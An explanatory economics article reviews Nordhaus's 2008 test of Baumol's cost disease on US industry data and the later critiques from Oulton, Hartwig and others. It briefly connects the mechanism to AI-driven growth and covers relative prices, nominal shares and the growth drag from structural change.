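# Nordhaus's test of Baumol's cost disease and what it implies for AI-driven growth

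## What is Baumol's cost disease, and why might it slow a whole economy?

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of costs and prices in industries with slow productivity growth to rise relative to those in the rest of the economy. The economist William Baumol described the pattern in the 1960s, with the performing arts, teaching and city services among the main examples. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the idea on data for 67 US industries from 1948 to 2001. He found that relative prices in lagging industries rose by almost exactly as much as their productivity lagged. Spending also shifted toward these industries, which took a little over half a percentage point off the country's annual productivity growth. Similarly, if artificial intelligence (AI) makes some kinds of work very cheap and leaves others much as they are, the others may come to absorb most spending and hold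 total growth down. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use Baumol's mechanism to model this possibility, with growth depending on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Nordhaus's figures give an idea of how strongly that mechanism has worked in the past.

### Why costs rise where productivity does not

Productivity is output per unit of input. Baumol reasoned about labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Nordhaus measured both labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In a stagnant industry, productivity grows more slowly than the economy's average, and in a progressive industry it grows faster.

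Baumol first made the argument with William Bowen, in a 1965 article on the finances of the performing arts and then in a book, *Performing Arts* (Baumol and Bowen 1966). They estimated that productivity in the whole economy had grown by roughly 2 percent a year over the previous half-century. Live performance had no comparable way to save labour, and they saw this as the root of the arts' financial troubles. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) gave the example of a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of players' time to perform. Neither critics nor audience would welcome an attempt to use less.

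The horn players' pay rises anyway. They could work elsewhere, where employers pay more each year because their workers produce more. Baumol therefore assumed that wages in the two kinds of industry go up and down together. He accepted that pay in one activity can fall behind for a while, but thought this could not continue indefinitely unless the activity was dying out.

Suppose that wages everywhere rise by 2 percent a year and that productivity in the progressive industry also rises by 2 percent. Each hour of work there costs 2 percent more and produces 2 percent more, so the labour cost per unit of output stays the same. In an industry with constant productivity, each hour also costs 2 percent more but produces no more than before. Its labour cost per unit therefore rises by 2 percent a year and doubles in about 35 years, even if the industry is well run. Baumol applied this reasoning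 to city governments, which spend largely on schools, police and hospitals. He argued that their costs would keep rising even under mayors who tried to eliminate waste and corruption.

General inflation does not affect this. Both industries pay the same wage, so the wage cancels out when one unit cost is divided by the other, and only the ratio of their productivities remains. Baumol ignored all costs other than labour to keep the mathematics short, and said the argument did not depend on this simplification.

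The premise Baumol regarded as essential was that an activity's technology determines whether it is stagnant. Someone who buys an air conditioner does not care how many hours went into making it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting them. In teaching, the hours are much of what the student pays for, and people judge a school partly by its class sizes. He called the difference a matter of degree. A jet saves a lecturer time on the way from New York to California, and the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance with far higher productivity. Nordhaus defines a stagnant industry purely by numbers, without any claim about why its productivity lags. His test can therefore show what follows from slow productivity growth, but not whether slow growth is inherent in teaching or music.

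### From one industry's costs to the whole economy's growth

Whether any of this slows the whole economy depends on how buyers react. To describe their reaction, we need to distinguish real from nominal output. An industry's real output is the quantity it produces, such as concerts played or cars built. Its nominal output is the money value of that quantity, and its nominal share is its fraction of the economy's total nominal output. Real and nominal output can move in opposite directions. If an orchestra plays 5 percent fewer concerts at prices 10 percent higher, its real output falls but its nominal output rises 4.5 percent.

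The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price changes by 1 percent. In the orchestra's case it is about 0.5 (economists often put a minus sign in front, since quantity falls as price rises). Demand is inelastic when this number, ignoring the minus sign, is below one, and buyers then spend more in total when the price rises. The elasticity of substitution is closely related and measures how readily buyers or producers replace one good, task or input with another as relative prices change. When it is zero, they use them in fixed proportions whatever the prices. When it is one, changes in quantity exactly offset changes in price, so each one's share of spending stays the same.

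Economy-wide growth is an average of industries' growth rates, weighted by each industry's share of nominal spending. Nordhaus compares a person who spends on computers, software and consumer electronics with one who spends on New York real estate, Picassos and three-star Parisian restaurants. The first person's real income grows much faster because the prices of the goods that person buys are falling. An economy that shifts its spending from the first basket toward the second will record slower growth, even if no industry has become less productive.

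In an example economy with two industries, each receives half of all spending at the start. Productivity grows by 3 percent a year, compounded continuously, in the progressive industry and not at all in the stagnant one. Labour is the only input, the number of workers is fixed, and everyone earns the same wage. After 50 years, the stagnant industry's price relative to the other's has risen by a factor of e^(0.03 × 50), or about 4.5, regardless of how buyers respond.

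The split of spending depends on how readily buyers substitute one industry's output for the other's. The ratio of spending on the stagnant industry to spending on the progressive one equals the price ratio raised to the power (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ at 0.5, this is the square root of 4.5, or about 2.1, so the stagnant industry takes 2.1/3.1, or 68 percent, of spending. Only the remaining 32 percent goes to the industry with productivity growth, so aggregate growth is 32 percent of 3 percent, or 0.96 percent a year. The table shows the results after 50 years for several elasticities. In every case aggregate growth starts at 1.5 percent a year.

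| Elasticity of substitution | Stagnant industry's nominal share | Stagnant industry's real output (start = 1) | Progressive industry's real output (start = 1) | Aggregate growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.96% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.4 | 7.3 | about 2.5% |

The price change is the same in all four rows, so the cost disease is equally severe in each. It requires only unequal productivity growth and a common wage. Nordhaus uses the term "growth disease" for the slowing of aggregate productivity growth as stagnant industries take a larger share of spending. This appears only in the top two rows, where demand is inelastic, and disappears at an elasticity of one. At an elasticity of two, growth speeds up because buyers cut their purchases from the expensive industry so much that a larger share of spending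 goes where productivity is rising.

Even in the top two rows, people keep getting richer, but more and more slowly. With an elasticity of 0.5, they end up with about 36 percent more of the stagnant industry's output than they began with, although output per hour there has not risen. The increase comes from workers who moved over from the progressive industry, which now needs fewer of them to produce nearly three times as much. At this elasticity, growth takes a century to fall to 0.55 percent. For any elasticity below one, growth drifts toward the stagnant industry's own rate of productivity growth, which is zero here. If that rate were 1 percent a year, overall growth would never fall below 1 percent.

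The example leaves out two factors that Baumol mentioned, rising incomes and government subsidies. People may want more health care and schooling as they grow richer, whatever happens to the price, and governments may subsidise services that buyers would otherwise give up. Either can raise a stagnant industry's nominal share even if demand is not price-inelastic.

### What Baumol claimed about growth

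Baumol's 1967 model has the same structure as this example, and its propositions match particular rows of the table. He first assumed an elasticity of one and showed that the stagnant sector's output would shrink toward zero relative to the other's. He then assumed that society kept the two outputs in a constant ratio, as in the row for an elasticity of zero. More and more of the labour force would have to move into the stagnant sector, and the economy's growth rate would be r / (1 + K·e^(rt)), where r is productivity growth in the progressive sector, t is time and K is a constant that reflects the chosen ratio. With r at 3 percent and K at one, the formula gives growth of 1.5 percent at the start, 0.55 percent after 50 years and 0.14 percent after 100. This decline is the basis for his most quoted conclusion, that with a constant labour force "the growth rate of the economy will asymptotically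 approach zero".

Baumol did not expect that condition to hold everywhere. He thought demand for higher education was inelastic, so families would keep paying rising fees. By contrast, fine handmade pottery had already shrunk to a small luxury trade, and great country houses had almost disappeared. In a 1968 reply to a critic, which Nordhaus quotes, Baumol wrote that he had meant to suggest a variety of possibilities for stagnant activities, not a single forecast for the whole group.

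Baumol took a firmer view in 1985, when he reported with Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff that the real output shares of progressive and stagnant sectors had stayed fairly constant since the war, while the stagnant services' shares of spending and of the labour force had risen dramatically. If that were right, the American economy would have been close to the case in the zero-elasticity row, where the drag on growth is heaviest. Nordhaus rejects the claim about real shares, which he says does not hold under better methods of measuring output.

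Nordhaus also corresponded with Baumol about the growth claim. In a message of October 28, 2004, quoted in a footnote by Nordhaus, Baumol said he had not meant that the disease would slow growth, and that he saw it as a cost disease and not a growth disease. This fits the conditional form of the 1967 result, but it fits less well with Baumol's warning in the 1967 paper that a shrinking share of workers in manufacturing might make it harder for the economy to keep up its rate of growth. Unequal productivity growth is enough to make some things more expensive, but we can tell only from data on spending whether it also slows growth.

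### The six hypotheses

Nordhaus drew six hypotheses from this work, each about what happens in industries where productivity grows slowly. For the first few, the two-industry example suggests that when one industry's productivity growth is a percentage point lower than another's, its price should rise a point faster and its real output should grow σ points more slowly. Its nominal output should then grow 1 − σ points faster, or more slowly if σ is above one.

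1. **Prices.** Costs and prices in stagnant industries rise relative to the average. This is the cost disease itself. It could fail to show up if firms with market power kept their productivity gains as profit, or if shifts in demand swamped differences in cost.
2. **Real output.** Stagnant industries grow more slowly in quantity, because their rising prices put buyers off. Strong enough growth in demand for services could hide the effect.
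3. **Nominal shares.** Theory gives no firm prediction here, since prices and quantities pull in opposite directions. Baumol sometimes assumed inelastic demand, in which case stagnant industries take a growing share of spending.
4. **Employment and hours.** Where demand is inelastic, faster productivity growth reduces an industry's need for workers, and labour collects in the stagnant industries. Where demand is elastic, the extra sales more than make up for the hours saved, and the progressive industry hires.
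5. **Wages and profits.** Gains in productivity may go to an industry's workers, to its owners or to its customers. In 1965 Baumol and Bowen had blamed low earnings in the performing arts on stagnant productivity, which sits awkwardly with the assumption that wages rise together. Baumol told Nordhaus in 2004 that he had since changed his mind and no longer thought stagnant industries necessarily paid badly.
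6. **Aggregate growth.** If stagnant industries take a rising nominal share, the average growth of productivity across the economy falls. This is the growth disease, and it depends on how the third hypothesis turns out.

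## What did the industry data show about prices, output, jobs and wages?

Nordhaus tested the first five hypotheses with industry accounts from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US output statistics. He measured each industry's output as value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other industries. The drawback is that people buy cars and not the value added of the car industry, but this measure shows more clearly where productivity improved. For example, the rapid productivity growth in electricity came mostly from generation, not from the fuel that power companies buy.

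### The regressions

For each outcome, Nordhaus estimated how its growth varied with productivity growth across industries. In its simplest form, the regression is

growth of the outcome in industry i = c + γ × (productivity growth in industry i) + error

where the outcome is the industry's price, real output, nominal output, hours worked or wage rate. The coefficient γ tells us how many percentage points faster the outcome grows when productivity growth is one point faster. If γ is −1 for prices, each extra point of productivity growth goes with one point less of price growth.

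Nordhaus ran 24 versions of the regression for each outcome, combining two measures of productivity (labour productivity and TFP), three groups of industries and four treatments of time. The three groups were the full set of 67 industries, 14 broad sectors, and 28 industries whose output he considered relatively well measured. Eight of the 67 drop out of the TFP regressions because the BEA publishes no capital data for them. Two of the time treatments compare industries' average growth rates, over 1948–2001 or over 1977–2000, when the data were better. The other two split the half-century at 1959, 1973 and 1989, and allow for fixed differences between industries and between periods. One of these uses only changes between periods, for example whether an industry's price growth slows when its productivity growth picks up.

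If firms charge a constant markup over cost, an extra point of productivity growth lowers price growth by one point. Real output then grows by −η points more, where η is the price elasticity of demand (a negative number). The coefficient γ in the regression of real output on productivity therefore estimates −η, but only if productivity growth is unrelated to everything else that affects demand. If a boom in air travel fills empty seats, for example, airlines' output and output per worker both rise, and the regression wrongly attributes growth that came from demand to productivity. Nordhaus assumes that productivity is independent of such shocks. He also averages over periods of a decade or more, so booms and recessions should matter little.

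### Prices and output

The table gives the average coefficient for each outcome. A t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error. If it is above about 2 or below about -2, the coefficient usually counts as distinguishable from zero.

| Growth in | Average of all 24 regressions | Average of the 8 for well-measured industries | Published t-statistic for the 8 | Range of the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
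| Prices | −0.94 | −0.965 | −7.4 | −1.23 to −0.80 |
| Real output | 0.67 | 0.76 | 8.1 | 0.63 to 0.95 |
| Nominal output | −0.27 | −0.21 | −1.2 | −0.47 to 0.06 |
| Hours worked | −0.26 | −0.26 | −2.7 | −0.37 to −0.07 |
| Wages | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.9 | −0.08 to 0.12 |

Nordhaus publishes only averages for nominal output. The range given here comes from adding the price and real-output coefficients in each regression, and the average of these sums matches his.

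The price result is very strong. The average coefficient of −0.965 is not significantly different from −1, and the t-statistic is above 3.8 in absolute value in all 24 regressions. Among the well-measured industries, differences in productivity growth over the half-century account for about 85 percent of the variance in relative price changes.

Real output also grew faster in industries where productivity grew faster. Among the well-measured industries, air transport, electronic equipment, telephones, trucking and wholesale trade had the fastest output growth, and all five had high productivity growth. But productivity growth explains only about 25 percent of the variance in real output growth across the well-measured industries over 1948–2001, whereas it explains most of the variance in relative price changes. We calculated the 25 percent figure from the t-statistic and number of observations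 in a regression with a single explanatory variable.

Nominal output is price times quantity, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of price and real output, and the coefficients add up the same way. For the well-measured industries, −0.965 + 0.759 = −0.206. If an industry's productivity grows one percentage point a year more slowly than another's for 53 years, these averages imply that, relative to the other industry, its price ends up about 67 percent higher, its real output about 33 percent lower, and its nominal output only about 12 percent higher.

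The real-output coefficients also imply a price elasticity of demand of −0.67 for all industries and −0.76 for the well-measured ones. Dividing the output coefficient by the price coefficient gives −0.71 and −0.79. Nordhaus settles on about −0.7, so demand is on average only mildly inelastic. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.75, the stagnant industry's nominal share in the previous section's two-industry example would rise from 50 to 59 percent in 50 years, and aggregate growth would fall from 1.5 to about 1.2 percent a year.

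### Jobs and pay

In the well-measured industries, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with about a quarter of a point less growth in hours worked. The results for the number of people employed were almost identical. In the regressions that use labour productivity, the hours result is not independent of the real-output result, because labour productivity is output divided by hours. The hours coefficient must equal the output coefficient minus one, apart from rounding. Over 1948–2001, for example, the hours coefficient is −0.284 and the output coefficient is 0.716.

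By the same calculation as for real output, productivity explains only 3 to 5 percent of the variance in hours growth among the well-measured industries over 1948–2001, and roughly a fifth to a quarter for the full set of industries. Nordhaus suggests that differences in technological change were the most important factor behind differences in employment growth, which seems too strong given these figures.

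Within manufacturing, the relationship between productivity growth and employment growth reverses. *The Sources of the Productivity Rebound and the Manufacturing Employment Puzzle* (Nordhaus 2005) used year-to-year changes in about twenty manufacturing industries. An extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.05 to 0.06 points more employment growth in 1955–2001, and with 0.10 to 0.40 points more in 1998–2003. Nordhaus attributes this to trade. An American manufacturer that cuts its price can take sales from foreign producers, so demand for its goods is elastic even if total demand for such goods is not. Output then rises by more than enough to offset the labour saved. The stronger relationship in the later period would fit an economy that had become more open to trade.

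Manufacturing employment nevertheless fell sharply in those years. Nordhaus attributes this to even faster productivity growth in competing countries such as China, whose falling prices took away more jobs than domestic productivity growth added. The trade explanation is plausible, but annual data are also more exposed to demand shocks. A good year for orders can raise both output per worker and hiring, which would produce a positive coefficient even if lower prices had no effect.

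Wages hardly depended on an industry's own productivity. Nordhaus takes the average coefficient across all 24 regressions, 0.017, and applies it to the widest gap in productivity growth between industries. On that estimate, wages in the industry with the fastest productivity growth would have risen about 8 percent more than in the one with the slowest over the 53 years. The actual range of wage growth across industries was 132 percent. He concludes that slow productivity growth does not explain low pay in the performing arts. He thinks the likelier causes are that people accept less money for work they enjoy, and that a few stars take most of the rewards.

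Owners also kept little of the gains. In a companion study, Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 4 percent of the total benefit of their innovations. They get around 10 percent at first, and competition then reduces their extra profits by about 20 percent a year. Taking wages and profits together, he concludes that consumers received at least 95 percent of the gains from productivity growth through lower prices. This supports Baumol's assumption that pay rises together across industries, and it explains why the cost disease appears so clearly in the data.

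### Are the price results an artefact of measurement?

Statisticians usually calculate an industry's real output by dividing its nominal output by a price index, so any error in the index pushes measured prices and measured productivity in opposite directions. Suppose two industries both have productivity growth of 2 percent a year and price growth of 3 percent, but the index for one misses improvements in quality and overstates its inflation by one percentage point. That industry's measured productivity growth will be 1 percent and its measured price growth 4 percent. On a plot of price growth against productivity growth, the line between the two industries will have a slope of exactly −1, even though their true growth rates are identical. Nordhaus names errors in price indexes as the major concern for his method.

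Nordhaus had come across a likely case in his 2005 paper. Between 1998 and 2003, the BEA's figures for the securities industry showed productivity per worker growing by 16.6 percent a year and relative prices falling by 14.6 percent a year, which fits a slope of −1 almost perfectly. But up to 2000, the agency had based the industry's output on the number of public orders for shares. Nordhaus doubted that these orders represented the whole industry, and suspected that much of the measured productivity growth reflected only falling commission rates.

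The same kind of error pushes the real-output coefficient toward 1 and the nominal-output and hours coefficients toward zero. We can roughly check whether errors in price indexes dominate the results by comparing the full set of industries with the well-measured group. If they did, the full set, where measurement is worse, should have a price coefficient closer to −1 and a nominal-output coefficient closer to zero. Its price coefficient is instead slightly further from −1, and its nominal-output coefficient is further from zero. The wage results also help, because hourly pay can be compared across industries without an industry price index. Since pay grew at broadly similar rates, we would expect relative prices to follow relative productivity fairly closely even with perfect indexes.

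Services such as health and education have a more basic problem, because their output measures, as Nordhaus acknowledges, actually measure inputs. If a hospital's recorded output is essentially the number of hours its staff work, its recorded productivity cannot rise, even if its patients' outcomes improve. The hospital then counts as stagnant because of an accounting convention, and its recorded price follows its costs.

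Kuosmanen and Zhou (2025), in *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement*, argue that the distortion can be even worse. They consider the case where statisticians value a public service at what it costs, and where TFP is this value divided by what the inputs could produce with the best available methods. If a school finds a cheaper mix of staff and equipment that can deliver the same teaching, its costs fall, so its recorded output and productivity fall too. Better technology also lowers measured TFP, because it raises what the inputs could produce without changing the recorded value. In the data they plot for Britain and Finland, measured TFP in education and in health and social work fell substantially between 1995 and 2020. The economist Erwin Diewert, whose classification of output measures they build on, expects measured TFP to stay constant under this convention, which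 would also miss a real improvement.

Nordhaus addresses these problems by testing 28 well-measured industries separately, and the price coefficient is about the same as in the full set. This is good evidence that the relationship holds where we can observe it properly. But 17 of the 28 are manufacturing industries, and the rest are farming, mining, transport, telephones, utilities and trade. The group excludes hospitals, schools, government and entertainment, which include most of Baumol's own examples. For them, the cost disease remains an inference from how other industries behave and from their employers' need to pay competitive wages.

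Hartwig (2010), in *'Baumol's Diseases': The Case of Switzerland*, ran similar regressions on labour productivity in 42 Swiss industries, with data mostly from the 1990s to 2007. His price coefficients averaged only about −0.2, which suggests that the arithmetic of price indexes does not guarantee a coefficient near −1. They were larger in magnitude when he compared growth over the whole period, at −0.40 for all industries and −0.48 for those that Nordhaus would count as well measured, so slow price adjustment may explain some of the difference from Nordhaus's result. Hartwig found little response in wages and concluded that profits had probably absorbed most of the gains. The almost complete pass-through to American consumers may therefore depend on how competitive markets are and on the length of the period studied.

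### The weakest step is from low productivity to a rising share of spending

The growth disease occurs only if stagnant industries take a rising nominal share, and the regressions are least conclusive on this point. The coefficient of −0.21 is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest error in either could remove it. Nordhaus calls the relationship "only marginally statistically significant". The sign is fairly consistent, since the price and output coefficients add up to a negative number in 21 of the 24 regressions, but these results are not independent because the regressions reuse the same industries and overlapping years.

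This overlap also affects the published t-statistics. Nordhaus calculated the summary figures as if the regressions were independent, which he says is clearly not the case. For the well-measured industries, each summary standard error matches the standard deviation of the eight coefficients, so it measures how much the estimate varies across specifications and leaves out the uncertainty within each regression. The hours result therefore looks stronger than it should. Its average has a t-statistic of −2.7, but none of the eight regressions has one that large in absolute value, and four are below 2.

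Errors in price indexes would hide part of a true shift in spending, but rising incomes could bias the results the other way, by creating an apparent price effect where there is none. The industries with the slowest nominal growth were leather, railroads, farming, coal mining and textiles, all of which had healthy productivity growth. Nordhaus attributes their decline largely to changes in what people buy as they get richer, to substitute products and to foreign competition. Social services, business services and health care had low measured productivity growth and were among the fastest growers in nominal terms. If rising incomes caused part of this shift, the regressions understate how much demand responds to price.

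In European data, unlike American data, progressive industries gained a larger share of nominal output. Hartwig's coefficients for nominal output in Switzerland averaged between 0.44 and 0.50. Progressive industries' real output grew faster there, as in the United States, but their prices fell too little to offset it. Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor (2026), in *Productivity growth in Europe*, also found positive coefficients for nominal output, using annual data for 1995–2020, and their price coefficients ranged from −0.04 to −0.52. Their estimates deserve less weight because the price and real-output coefficients do not add up to the nominal ones. With labour productivity and all countries included, the first two sum to 0.34, but the reported nominal coefficient is 0.67.

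## How much did the shift toward stagnant industries slow growth, and has the finding held up?

The regressions leave it uncertain whether slow productivity growth raises an industry's nominal share. We can still measure the growth disease, because aggregate growth is an average of industries' growth rates weighted by their nominal shares. We only need to keep the growth rates at their actual values and change the shares.

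### The fixed-shares calculation

Nordhaus calls the result the fixed-shares growth rate. For the shares of a chosen year T, it is

fixed-shares growth rate = Σ (productivity growth of industry i) × (nominal share of industry i in year T)

where Σ means the sum over all industries. If the rate is lower with the shares of a later year, spending has moved toward stagnant industries.

Nordhaus did the calculation with the shares from each of five years. The table gives his results for TFP growth, in percent a year. They cover the industries with capital data, which produced 83 percent of US output in 2001. The last row uses each year's actual shares.

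| Industry shares used | Growth in 1948–59 | Growth in 1959–73 | Growth in 1973–89 | Growth in 1989–2001 | Whole period, 1948–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 1.61 | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.73 | 1.49 |
| 1959 | 1.75 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.34 |
| 1973 | 1.71 | 1.26 | 0.83 | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| 1989 | 1.51 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| 2001 | 1.34 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 1.11 | 0.85 |
| Actual shares | 1.64 | 1.32 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 1.12 |

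Over the whole period, TFP would have grown by 1.49 percent a year with the industry mix of 1948 and by 0.85 percent with the mix of 2001, a difference of 0.64 percentage points. Nordhaus also did the calculation for labour productivity and sums up both sets of results as a loss of "slightly more than ½ percentage point" a year.

This figure compares the first industry mix with the last, so it overstates the average loss over the half-century. The American economy moved gradually from one mix to the other, and its actual TFP growth was 1.12 percent a year, 0.37 points lower than it would have been with the 1948 mix. Had the mix stayed fixed for those 53 years, TFP would have been about 22 percent higher by 2001. The larger figure fairly describes the drag toward the end of the period. In 1989–2001, actual growth was 0.60 points below what the 1948 mix would have produced, whereas in 1948–59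 it was slightly above.

Actual growth fell from 1.64 percent in 1948–59 to 1.13 percent in 1989–2001. With 1948 shares, it would have risen from 1.61 to 1.73 percent, so by this measure the shift in spending seems to explain the entire slowdown. With the shares of any of the other four years, growth still falls by 0.23 to 0.32 points, and the shift accounts for only about 37 to 55 percent of the decline. The 1948 result apparently differs because some industries whose shares shrank in the 1950s had rapid productivity growth later, and only the 1948 shares give them much weight.

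The slowdown after 1973 also came largely from within industries. Actual TFP growth was 0.73 percentage points lower in 1973–89 than in 1959–73. With industry shares fixed at their levels in 1959 or any later year, it would still have fallen by 0.40 to 0.47 points.

### What the calculation leaves open

The table shows that spending moved toward slow industries, but not why. The cause may have been rising relative prices, as Baumol argued, or rising incomes. In the two-industry example, the price elasticity implied by Nordhaus's regressions would lower growth by only about 0.3 percentage points in 50 years, roughly half of his 0.64. Larger differences in productivity growth between industries could account for the rest, but so could rising incomes.

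The loss of 0.37 points also depends on the pattern of demand assumed in the frozen economy, where constant nominal shares mean an elasticity of substitution of one and no effect of income on the mix. If buyers had instead kept to the 1948 proportions of real output, the stagnant industries' nominal shares would have risen much more, and growth would have slowed more than it did. Nor does the figure measure how fast the economy would have grown if the slow industries had been more productive.

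The reason for the shift also matters for measuring living standards. If shares changed only because people's tastes changed, and prices had no influence, someone with the tastes of 2001 would judge the past half-century by how much more of the 2001 mix the economy could produce, which grew 0.85 percent a year. By this standard, the loss relative to the 1948 mix is the full 0.64 points, and the official growth rate of 1.12 percent is too high. These figures are only a rough guide to living standards, because the shares describe what industries produced, not what households bought.

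### A much smaller drag in consumer spending

Data on household purchases give a much lower figure. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used BEA data on 89 categories of consumer spending. He estimated how growth in spending on each category varied with growth in its price, and took falling relative prices as a sign of technological progress. From 1929 to 2012, spending generally grew faster in categories whose prices grew faster, so demand was again inelastic. But he estimated that changing spending shares affected total consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

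His explanation is that the shares of industries with high and low productivity growth had hardly changed over the previous two decades. This accounts for a small drag in recent years, but it doesn't fully explain why the two estimates differ, because most of the period in his earlier study came before those two decades.

The two sets of data also measure different things. A restaurant meal depends on farmers, truck drivers and power plants as well as cooks, so productivity growth probably varies less between consumer products than between industries. If so, the same shift in shares would have a smaller effect. Consumer spending also excludes the machinery and software that firms buy. Nordhaus calls consumption the more natural place to study how people substitute between goods. The lower estimate deserves at least as much weight as the higher one for judging living standards.

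Information technology was an exception to the general pattern. Nordhaus examined six categories separately, including telephones, internet services and computers, and found that their combined share of spending rose in every period even as their prices fell. But a statistical analysis of the six did not consistently show elastic demand.

### Stagnant industries that sell to other firms

Baumol's argument concerns things that people buy for themselves, such as concerts and schooling. But many of the services that have expanded fastest, including accounting, advertising and legal advice, are sold largely to other firms. Oulton (1999), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, showed that a shift of workers into such industries can raise aggregate growth, even if productivity there grows slowly.

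In Oulton's example, consumers buy only cars, and car makers use labour and business services. Suppose that TFP grows by 2 percent a year in car making and by 0.5 percent in business services. Progress in car making counts in full because it applies to the whole value of a car, and progress in business services adds to it in proportion to that industry's share of the workforce. With a fifth of workers in business services, total growth is 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1 percent a year. With three fifths, it is 2.3 percent. Workers will move into business services if car makers can readily replace their own labour with purchased services (an elasticity of substitution above one), because those services are becoming cheaper relative to labour.

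Baumol accepted the point in a 2001 interview quoted by Hartwig and Krämer. He called it a paradoxical result he had overlooked and said Oulton was "absolutely right."

The fixed-shares calculation has a related weakness because it uses value added. As car makers buy in more services, their value added becomes a smaller part of the price of a car, so the same improvement in car making counts as a larger percentage of value added. In the example, the car industry's measured TFP growth rises from 2/0.8 = 2.5 percent to 2/0.4 = 5 percent. Applying the later growth rates to both sets of shares gives a fixed-shares rate of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.1 percent with the early shares and 2.3 percent with the late ones. We would conclude that the shift had reduced growth by 1.8 points, when growth had in fact risen by 0.2 points. This effect could explain some of the drag in Nordhaus's table, since business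 services were among the fastest-growing American industries in nominal terms and had low measured TFP growth.

To avoid the problem, Oulton used Domar weights. An industry's Domar weight is its total sales, including sales to other industries, divided by the value of the economy's final output, so the weights add up to more than one. British TFP grew 0.94 percent a year over 1973–95 with 1995 weights and 0.85 percent with 1979 weights, so structural change had raised growth slightly. The weight of financial and business services rose from 0.084 to 0.198, which added 0.08 percentage points. The decline of mining and oil refining, where measured TFP was falling, added about as much, but shifts away from other goods industries offset most of that gain.

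### Did business services really help?

Oulton's result holds only if productivity in the expanding services grows at least a little. Hartwig and Krämer (2017), in *The Growth Disease at 50*, checked this with EU KLEMS, an international database of productivity by industry. For Britain over the same years, they found that structural change had lowered annual TFP growth by 0.33 percentage points, while Oulton's figures imply that it raised growth by 0.09 points.

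The results differ for two main reasons. In Oulton's data, TFP measured on value added grew by 0.98 percent a year in British financial and business services, but in EU KLEMS it fell by 1.33 percent. Manufacturing's Domar weight fell by only 0.027 in Oulton's data but by 0.365 in EU KLEMS. Definitions may explain part of this gap, since Oulton excluded sales between firms in the same sector and Hartwig and Krämer describe no such step.

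They then extended the test to six large economies. For each industry, they multiplied the change in its Domar weight by its average TFP growth. The totals compare the first and last industry mix, so they correspond to Nordhaus's 0.64, not to the average loss of 0.37.

| Country | Period | Effect of services' changing weights (points) | Effect of all industries' changing weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
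| France | 1980–2007 | +0.06 | −0.12 |
| Germany | 1991–2007 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Italy | 1970–2007 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| Japan | 1973–2006 | −0.12 | −0.33 |
| Britain | 1970–2007 | −0.13 | −0.58 |
| United States | 1977–2007 | −0.20 | −0.46 |

The total is negative in all six countries. For the United States it is about 0.015 points for each year that passed, close to Nordhaus's 0.012. This is useful support because the weights allow for sales between firms. But the data also differ in other ways. EU KLEMS puts average American TFP growth at 0.23 percent a year for 1977–2007, far below most of the figures in Nordhaus's table.

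TFP in business services fell in all of these countries. Oulton doubts that the fall was real, because it would suggest that firms were becoming less efficient or forgetting what they knew. Hartwig and Krämer answer that many such firms are too small to be efficient and face little competition, but they concede that measurement is poor. Around 2000, nearly half of Europe's national statistical offices used unsuitable price indexes for business services.

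They therefore repeated the calculation with TFP growth set to zero wherever it was negative in finance or business services. The overall effect stayed negative everywhere except in Germany. Oulton had proposed a larger correction, which sets TFP growth in business services equal to the market economy average. With that correction, the effect stayed negative in the United States, Britain and Italy and became positive in the other three countries.

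Even with these checks, the estimated drag may be too large. As Oulton noted, if business services improved more than the statistics show, the firms that bought them used more inputs than recorded, so their own productivity grew more slowly than measured. A full correction would lower productivity growth in manufacturing, for example, and manufacturing's shrinking weight would then reduce overall growth by less. But Oulton's argument does not remove the growth disease altogether. Hartwig and Krämer cite a 2007 model by Hiroaki Sasaki in which services go both to firms and to consumers, and growth still declines in the long run.

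### Faster productivity growth in services

Another challenge concerns the premise that services are stagnant. Nordhaus cites a 2003 article by Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth, *"Baumol's Disease" Has Been Cured*, which pointed to faster productivity growth in American service industries. His own table partly supports this. With 2001 shares, which favour the industries that had expanded most, TFP growth rose from 0.38 percent in 1973–89 to 1.11 percent in 1989–2001. With 1948 shares it rose less, from 1.27 to 1.73 percent, so the industries that had gained in importance were catching up.

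The expanding industries had not caught up completely. In 1989–2001, growth was still 0.62 percentage points lower with 2001 shares than with 1948 shares, compared with 0.89 points in 1973–89. Part of the improvement may be measurement error, as in the securities industry. A cure for the cost disease would require the expanding industries to match the average permanently, and one period of faster growth cannot show that they will.

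### Results from Switzerland and the rest of Europe

Hartwig found that changes in industry shares raised growth in Switzerland, the opposite of Baumol's growth disease. Over 1990–2007, the economy would have grown by 1.22 percent a year with the industry shares of 1990 and by 1.62 percent with those of 2007. Finance was the main reason, as banks and similar firms increased their nominal share from 3.8 to 9.2 percent while their measured productivity grew by 3.8 percent a year. Communications and insurance also combined rapid productivity growth with rising nominal shares. Manufacturing fit Baumol's prediction, with strong productivity growth and a falling nominal share.

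This is weaker evidence against Nordhaus than it appears, because Hartwig weighted each industry's real output growth, whereas Nordhaus weighted its productivity growth. An industry that expands only by hiring more people has fast output growth and usually a rising nominal share, so it raises the Swiss result even if its productivity doesn't improve. Hartwig also acknowledges severe measurement problems in finance, the industry that matters most here. The Swiss regressions do suggest that spending moved toward progressive industries, but the 0.40-point gain probably overstates the benefit.

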